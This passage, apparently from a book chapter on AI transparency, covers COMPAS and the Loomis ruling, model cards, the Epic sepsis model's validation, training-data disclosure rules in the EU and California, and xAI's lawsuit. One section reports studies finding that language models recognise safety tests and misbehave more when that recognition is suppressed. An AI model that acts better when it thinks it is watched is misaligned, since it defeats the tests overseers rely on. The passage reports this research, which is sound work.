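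Outsiders could test the scores against what people later did without knowing the formula. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study in California found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. New York reported satisfactory accuracy. Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

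How COMPAS calculated its scores was much harder to establish. The news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores. Rudin objects that this model may not reflect how COMPAS works. COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and ProPublica's model could still match its scores by using race instead. She also writes that COMPAS doesn't seem to depend heavily on past crimes, whereas Northpointe's guide says that criminal history is the main factor, a disagreement that access to the formula would have resolved.

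The secrecy may have bought little accuracy. On the Broward County data, CORELS took under a minute to find a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for three kinds of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

According to Rudin, this rule has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. She adds that experts designed COMPAS without using machine learning. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if Northpointe published it.

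The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the answers and argue against the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. But it barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. It also required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence.

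Every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must now carry a written warning. The warning must state that the developer, Northpointe, keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about how COMPAS scores minority offenders. It must also state that no Wisconsin validation study has been completed and that COMPAS wasn't developed for sentencing. The court didn't require Northpointe to disclose the formula, so a judge who reads the warning knows to be careful but can't tell whether a particular score is too high or too low.

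### Gaming and trade secrets

Besides protecting a product, secrecy can stop people from gaming a model. Suppose a loan is worth £500 to an applicant with low savings, and for £50 someone will top up their account for a week so that their savings look healthy. If the applicant thinks there is a chance p that this will turn a refusal into an approval, it is worth paying when:

p × £500 > £50

So they will do it if p is above 10%, and disclosure changes p. Someone who knows only that the bank uses savings might guess that p is 50% and pay. Someone with the complete table and the pass mark of 75 would know that p is zero, because savings never change the decision. Here the fullest disclosure would save the applicant £50 and spare the bank some misleading data.

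At a pass mark of 85, the table would have the opposite effect. A person with low savings who has always paid on time scores 80, and topping up their savings would raise the score to 90. If everyone like this did so, the bank would approve them along with an equal number of genuine savers. Only 85 in every hundred of those approved would repay, although all of them had scored 90.

Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed, because improving a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. In this example, the bank could use average savings over a year, which a one-week top-up would barely change. The reply works less well for the fraud model, because a thief can learn to avoid one of its 87 features and still commit fraud.

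Trade secrets are a harder problem, since a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and paying developers a lump sum for models that they release to the public. She admits that too broad a ban could discourage useful work. Her weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. That seems easier to defend, because a court could then see what it was getting in return for the secrecy. (In the EU, as described earlier, a regulator or court can examine the secret itself and decide how much to pass on.)

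### When other features stand in for race or sex

A bank might publish its list of features partly to show that it doesn't consider race, but an accurate list can still mislead. Suppose 30% of loan applicants in group A and 70% in group B have missed a payment. At a pass mark of 75, the bank rejects only the applicants who have missed a payment, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The model doesn't use group membership, and even its complete rule wouldn't reveal this difference. Finding it requires comparing results by group, which is part of disclosing performance.

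A feature that carries information about another in this way is a proxy. Removing one proxy may not help if a model has dozens of features, because several together, such as postcode, occupation and first name, can identify a group almost as well. European law covers this as indirect discrimination, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods* (El-Sharif et al., 2022) describes as less favourable treatment of a protected group through a "seemingly neutral criterion". The paper also concludes that post-hoc explanations can't establish that a model doesn't discriminate.

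Leaving out a protected feature can also make predictions worse. In *Loomis*, both sides appeared to accept that men reoffend more often than women on average. The court concluded that a tool that ignored sex would overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. The court allowed COMPAS to consider sex for the sake of accuracy, but it didn't decide whether an equal protection claim would have succeeded, because Loomis had not brought one.

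### Public registers

People can ask about a model's features only if they know that the model exists. The UK government publishes a register of algorithms used in the public sector, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record describes a tool's purpose, its role in decisions and the data it uses, but doesn't have to include the complete rule. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which criticised the slow progress. There is no full count of the tools in use, so the share those 33 represented is unknown, and someone who doesn't find a tool in the register can't conclude that no algorithm played a part in their case.

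## Disclosing how well a model performs

People can learn from a public register that the bank's loan model exists and which features it uses, but not whether it makes good decisions. To show that, the bank has to compare its decisions with what borrowers go on to do. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 250 of each of the four kinds. The bank approves the 500 who have never missed a payment and refuses the other 500. Because the scores are accurate, the results follow from them:

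| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Refused | 225 | 275 | 500 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The bank makes the right decision for 425 + 275 applicants, so the model's accuracy is 70%. That is only a little better than approving everyone, which would be right 65% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 70 would raise accuracy to 80%, because 175 of the 250 extra borrowers would repay. The bank may still have a good reason not to do so. If a default costs it three times what a repaid loan earns, a loan breaks even at a 75% chance of repayment, which is exactly where the pass mark is. Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a regulator needs to see them separately:

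- Of the applicants the bank approves, 15% default (75 of 500).
- Of the applicants it refuses, 45% would have repaid (225 of 500).
- Of everyone who would repay, the bank refuses 35% (225 of 650).
- Of everyone who would default, it approves 21% (75 of 350).

A regulator can use these figures to compare the bank with its competitors, ask whether it turns away too many good borrowers, and check a year later whether defaults are still at 15%. But a real bank could count only the 75 defaults, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could estimate the 225 from its own scores, which assumes that the scores are right, or it could lend to some refused applicants at random and see how many repay. Lending to 100 of them would be expensive, because about 55 would default.

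The refused applicant learns much less. The 45% is an average over people who score 70 and people who score 20, so this applicant, who scores 20, would be wrong to take it as their own chance of repaying. They also can't tell why the bank refused them. Savings never change a decision at this pass mark, so a model that used only missed payments would produce the same table of results.

### The model card, part by part

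In 2018, hardly any developers published figures like these in a standard form. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a document of one or two pages. It has nine parts, which the bank could fill in as follows:

| Part of the card | What the developer reports | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | The bank's credit team; a table of four scores |
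| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Personal loans, not mortgages |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Ethnicity, age, source of the payment record |
| Metrics | Measures and pass marks, with reasons for choosing them | The four error rates at a pass mark of 75 |
| Evaluation data | The test cases and why the developer chose them | The 1,000 applicants |
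| Training data | The same for the training cases, or at least an outline | Past loans |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by ethnicity, by age and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps against them | What a wrong refusal costs an applicant |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests needed | No outcomes for refused applicants |

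The results by group are the most important part of the proposal. In the earlier example, 30% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B had missed a payment. Suppose low savings are equally common in both groups and the scores are accurate for both. The bank's results would then look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bank approves | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 64% |
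| Approved applicants who default | 15% | 15% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 45% | 45% |
| Good borrowers the bank refuses | 18% | 55% |
| Bad borrowers the bank approves | 39% | 10% |

A bank that published only the third and fourth rows could say that its model treats the groups identically, even though group B applicants who would repay are three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. The dispute over COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, took this form. Northpointe pointed out that a high score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants, while ProPublica pointed out that black defendants who didn't reoffend were much more likely to have received a high score than white defendants who didn't. Both claims were right. When groups differ in how often they repay or reoffend, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these rates at once. Mitchell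 and colleagues recommend that developers list all four error rates and explain which they prioritised.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends giving results for combinations of groups, citing a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that since it hired both women and black people, it couldn't have discriminated against black women. Separate results by sex and by race would both have looked acceptable. Dividing people by several traits at once soon produces small groups, which makes the results less certain. If the bank refused only 20 people in one group and found that 45% would have repaid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 67%, so the card should also give such a range.

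The paper includes two finished cards. One describes a program that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. Its overall error rates were between 4% and 14%, but an unusually large share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. The card also discloses that the test photos had no labels for race or skin type, so nobody could compare error rates by either. The other card covers a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. The first version's results would have misled anyone using the fifth, so a card needs updating with every release.

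Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not, and they also recommended outside audits.

### From model cards to system cards

A loan model does one task, so a small table can cover its errors. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't list every use in advance, and the model's behaviour also depends on the filters, instructions and tools around it. For these products, companies began to publish longer documents called system cards. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes system cards as the latest step in a series that began with model cards and similar documents for datasets.

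Companies include quite different things in the documents they publish about their models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by outside testers and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on tasks. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint and safeguards.

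A bank that wants a language model to read loan files could learn from a system card how easily people can trick the model into giving dangerous advice, but it would probably not find how often the model misreads bank statements. To measure that, the bank would have to test the model itself on files whose contents it already knows.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States learned the value of local testing from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, offered the tool as part of its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, so it was fairly simple, but Epic kept the details private. The company had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its documents for customers reported an AUC, the ranking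 measure used earlier for credit models, of 0.76 to 0.83. (The loan model's AUC is 0.80.)

In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the software, a test on data from a place or time the developer did not use. They studied 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, according to a definition based on clinical criteria. The software had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. Using only scores from before the sepsis began, the researchers found an AUC of 0.63.

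They also looked at what would happen if the hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Even correct alerts often helped little, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alerts. Its accuracy was 80%, lower than the 93% that a model that never raised an alert would have scored.

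Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The gap more likely comes from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. Both figures may be correct, but a doctor needs a warning before the illness is obvious. A hospital that knew only Epic's AUC couldn't have known whether it included scores from after sepsis began.

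Later studies support this reading. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, with worse results where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer. In 2024, another Michigan team found that the model did little better than chance when it had to predict sepsis before doctors ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so the model's predictions seemed to reflect the doctors' own suspicions.

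A weak predictor may still help if it prompts someone to act. In a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues showed Epic's sepsis alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some of 598 patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders as a feature, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The original model's results therefore don't carry over to the new version, which a hospital would have to test separately.

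### What weakens the results for current AI models

A test is supposed to show how a model handles cases it has never seen. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes published test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it did. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so a high score doesn't always depend on having seen the questions before.

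Unreported choices in how a company ran its tests can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the chance rises to:

1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

A company can honestly report either number as long as it states how many attempts it allowed. Choosing which version of a model to report has a similar effect. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public ranking before it released Llama 4. If the loan bank tested 27 models that were each really 70% accurate, using a fresh sample of 1,000 applicants for each, the best would typically score about 73% by luck alone. A bank that published only that score would be reporting a real measurement but overstating how well the model works.

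Language models may also recognise when they are being tested, a problem that could not arise with the loan table. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. If a model behaved better when it detected a test, its system card would be too optimistic about its behaviour in normal use.

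Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said during safety tests in 2025 that it seemed to be in a test. When its researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to such remarks, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A method for explaining the model's internal activity thus helped to check a disclosure about its performance. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, also reports signs that the model recognised tests. A low rate of bad behaviour in safety tests is therefore weaker evidence when the model can tell that it is being tested.

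### What published cards leave out

These problems all concern published results, but many developers publish very few. The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), covers about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Developers filled in the sections on training most often, and most often left those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Downloads of those models then tended to rise, so developers may benefit from writing a good card.

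Mamirov and colleagues studied a smaller but more recent sample of 100 cards from the same site, and distinguished parts with real detail from parts that only mention a subject. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% had something on safety tests and about 60% on bias, but often without much depth. Only about 20% dealt with interpretability, which is still more than *Model Cards Revisited* found in its sample. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, so someone comparing the models would have trouble finding the same fact in each card.

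The researchers then scored the public documentation of 50 models, giving most weight to safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic achieved about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Out of 200 possible points in each category, or 4 per model, the models lost 148 for deception tests, 124 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 for child safety.

These scores are rough. Three language models judged the documents that an automated search had found, so a company could lose points because the search missed a page. They also measure how much a company has written about a subject, not whether it is true. (The Foundation Model Transparency Index, covered in the next section, uses information that developers supply themselves.)

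Writing cards takes time, so some researchers want language models to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. An automatically written card with no blank sections might therefore contain more invented details, and a false report of bias testing is less useful to a reader than a blank section.

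### The US rule on health software

The United States tried making this kind of disclosure compulsory for health software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

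HTI-1, a rule ONC published in January 2024, required certified software that came with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. Some attributes resemble the opening parts of a model card, such as who developed and funded the tool, what it is for and when not to use it. Others cover the training data and the steps taken against bias. Four concern external validation, including who carried it out and on which patients, and five concern measured performance and fairness. The rest deal with monitoring and updates. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

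The rule covered tools such as a sepsis alert from a record supplier. A hospital that had the attributes could have asked whether anyone outside the company had tested the alert. But the rule didn't require the developer to commission such a test. If no external results existed, the developer could mark those attributes as unavailable.

ONC proposed to abolish the requirements after less than a year. Its proposal, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025 and gave several reasons:

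- Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care.
- ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that a hospital had dropped or tested an algorithm because of one.
- The expected savings had not appeared. In 2024, ONC had estimated that hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years.
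- The rule bound makers of certified records but not other companies selling similar AI tools, and ONC lacked the power to cover them all.
- Developers considered the requirements a burden that held back innovation.

The proposal also cited changes in presidential policy. HTI-1 had referred to two executive orders, one on equity and one on AI safety, that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order required agencies to review rules connected with the AI safety order. ONC conceded that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before President Biden signed the AI safety order, but said that many of the aims were the same.

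The evidence for the proposal was weak. ONC's source for the claim about busy clinicians was a letter from the trade association of health-record companies, which had to pay to comply with the rule. The lack of public records of anyone using the attributes is also weak evidence, since hospitals rarely publish how they choose software and the rule didn't require them to. Still, ONC had predicted large benefits, and nobody had shown that they were occurring. One year was probably too short to settle the matter.

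Several groups asked ONC to keep the requirements. The Minnesota Department of Health compared a model card to a nutrition label that helps providers vet products, and warned that providers might be unable to evaluate a tool properly without facts such as the demographics of its training data. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which speaks for long-term care, asked for AI model cards and audit trails. In a related request, AAFP (2026), the family physicians' association, urged ONC to strengthen its requirement for real-world testing of certified software instead of removing it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of comments on the source attributes opposed their removal. Some pointed out that the main readers of the attributes had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the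 bedside.

ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026, removing both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. These requirements end on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the whole rule as a way to reduce burdens and support innovation. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that ONC had not seen enough benefit from the attributes to justify their cost, and that the attributes affected relatively few developers. ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026), the trade association behind the letter, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

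Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $108.1 million a year. The $1.55 billion in the title is the present value of saving that amount every year forever, discounted at 7%. That total covers all of HTI-5, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so the savings from model cards must be smaller.

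ONC did drop another plan, to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, after providers objected that they would have to check for these features themselves. Gayed notes that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to make demands in a contract. The same argument applies to model cards. A large hospital can insist on the 31 facts when it buys a sepsis model, as Nonalgorithmic advises, but a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. Many such tools also fall outside the FDA's review.

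Performance figures can still become public through lawsuits. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, is testing AI in six states to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

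## Disclosing what data a model was trained on

A model's performance figures can look sound even when its training data is wrong. Suppose the loan bank's training data included 1,000 past borrowers with healthy savings and a missed payment on file. Of these, 700 repaid their loans, so the model gives such people a score of 70, and the bank refuses them. But 500 of the missed payments were actually made on time and were recorded wrongly when the bank's payment system failed one weekend in 2019. Those 500 borrowers had always paid on time, and 450 of them (90%) repaid their loans. Of the 500 who really had missed a payment, only 250 (50%) did. The score of 70 averages the two groups, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second.

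An explanation of the model can't reveal the mistake. SHAP or a counterfactual would correctly show that the model lowers the score for a missed payment, and a test on other loans from the same period would confirm that about 70% of such borrowers repay. But anyone who looked up the dates of the missed payments would see that half fell on the same weekend. The bank could then correct its records and retrain the model. People with a false entry would score 90 and get their loans, and people who really missed a payment would score 50.

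### Datasheets and provenance

Electronic components come with a datasheet that describes how they behave and what they are for. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for datasets. Their version has more than 50 questions in seven groups, which the bank might answer like this:

| Part of the datasheet | Typical questions | In the loan case |
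|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and with whose money? | The bank, to run its accounts and not to predict repayment |
| Composition | What does each record represent? Are there known errors or gaps? | One past borrower; no refused applicants |
| Collection | How and when did the data arrive? Did people know? | Automatic entries from the payment system, 2015–2020 |
| Cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change, and did they keep the original? | A payment one day late counts as missed |
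| Uses | Which tasks suit the data, and which don't? | Personal loans, not mortgages |
| Distribution | Who else gets the data, and on what terms? | Nobody outside the bank |
| Maintenance | Who corrects mistakes, and how can people report them? | The credit team |

The question about known errors would reveal the system failure only if the person filling in the datasheet knew about it. The failure is more likely to be found if the developer also records provenance, which covers where the data came from, who made it and under what terms the developer obtained it. If the bank kept the source and date of every entry, an auditor could compare the missed payments with the IT department's log of failures, even if nobody in the credit team remembered the incident.

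Developers also need to know where data came from to decide whether they may use it, and this information is easily lost when people copy and combine datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

From December 2027, after a postponement, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to document the origin of their training data for the authorities. The two main duties to inform the public cover general-purpose and generative AI. They wouldn't cover the bank's four-row table, but would matter if the bank had a language model read its loan files.

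### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duty also covers models released under open-source licences.

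In the first part of the form, the provider identifies itself and the model, describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the latest date of collection. It also states the amount of each type of data by choosing one of three ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges instead of the precise figures the think tank had proposed.

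The second part deals with each source of data separately:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description |
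| Websites the provider crawled | Name, purpose and behaviour of the crawler; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the AI models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. In the third part, the provider explains how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU copyright law, and how it removes illegal content.

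The European Commission asks for less detail where it sees more risk to trade secrets. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they can report a licensing agreement by ticking two boxes. They must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. (Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.) A larger company that crawled 5 million domains would list 500,000, and an illustrator's small website might well be among the other 4.5 million. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular site.

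OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI chose the top range for all four types of data, including more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It named three of its own earlier models as sources of synthetic data. It also named its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it from now on.

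Other answers are less helpful. OpenAI listed Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages published in dated editions, but did not say which editions it used. The form has "Yes" and "No" boxes for whether the provider has licensed data. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to content. Under domain names, it gave kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no names. The form calls for a list and gives "example.com" as a sample entry, although OpenAI could defend its answer by citing the Commission's notice, which mentions a "summarised narrative form".

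In its answers about user data, OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with the AI model and "Yes" for its other services, naming ChatGPT and Codex as examples of those services. Someone who read only the first answer might conclude that OpenAI didn't train the model on people's chats.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64 for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. These are some of the grades:

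| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative aimed to build models on open, well-documented data, so they have little difficulty publishing a full summary. The AI Accountability Lab's grades reflect its own method, but its specific complaints are easy to check. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the particular websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

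Most large developers were late as well. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine providers. The deadline seems to have led companies to publish the form, but not to complete all of it.

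### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before making a system available to Californians, whether free or paid. It also covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no size threshold and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). The loan bank could therefore have to publish a summary if it fine-tuned a language model for a public chatbot, but not if only its own staff used the model.

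Unlike the EU's form, the law leaves the layout to the developer. It lists twelve topics, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers them for all the company's systems in five short paragraphs:

| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
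| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright; some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Partners give access to some data |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
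| Cleaning and processing | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses every topic, but a novelist who wants to know whether the company used her books learns only that it uses some material that may be under copyright. She also can't compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI gives the same answers for both. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives March 2013 as the approximate start of the period for crawled data, five years before the date on the California page. Older material that others had crawled might account for the difference, but neither document explains it.

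Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is easier to use because its numbered headings follow the law's list. But under "Sources and Owners of Datasets", it also gives only categories, such as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", and names no owner. The law firm Goodwin predicted that early filings would influence later ones. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as guideposts that many other developers appeared to have been waiting for.

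### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, it said, gave away no trade secrets. It then asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case went on. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments.

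xAI's first argument was that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had argued about AI companies in general and hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique, that they differed in size from its competitors', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way.

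xAI also argued that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. The judge decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. For commercial speech, California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could make use of the information. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value. OpenAI's page could serve as such evidence. The vaguer the summaries that California accepts, the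 harder it becomes to argue that they help anyone choose.

Finally, xAI called the law too vague, partly because it doesn't define "dataset". The judge noted that xAI had used the word throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports the state's reply that the required facts are "classic commercial speech". A brief supporting the law, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should generally be lenient towards laws that require accurate information about products. The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will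 settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities began a broader comparison of companies, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), was published in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern data, including whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data and whether it describes its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked.

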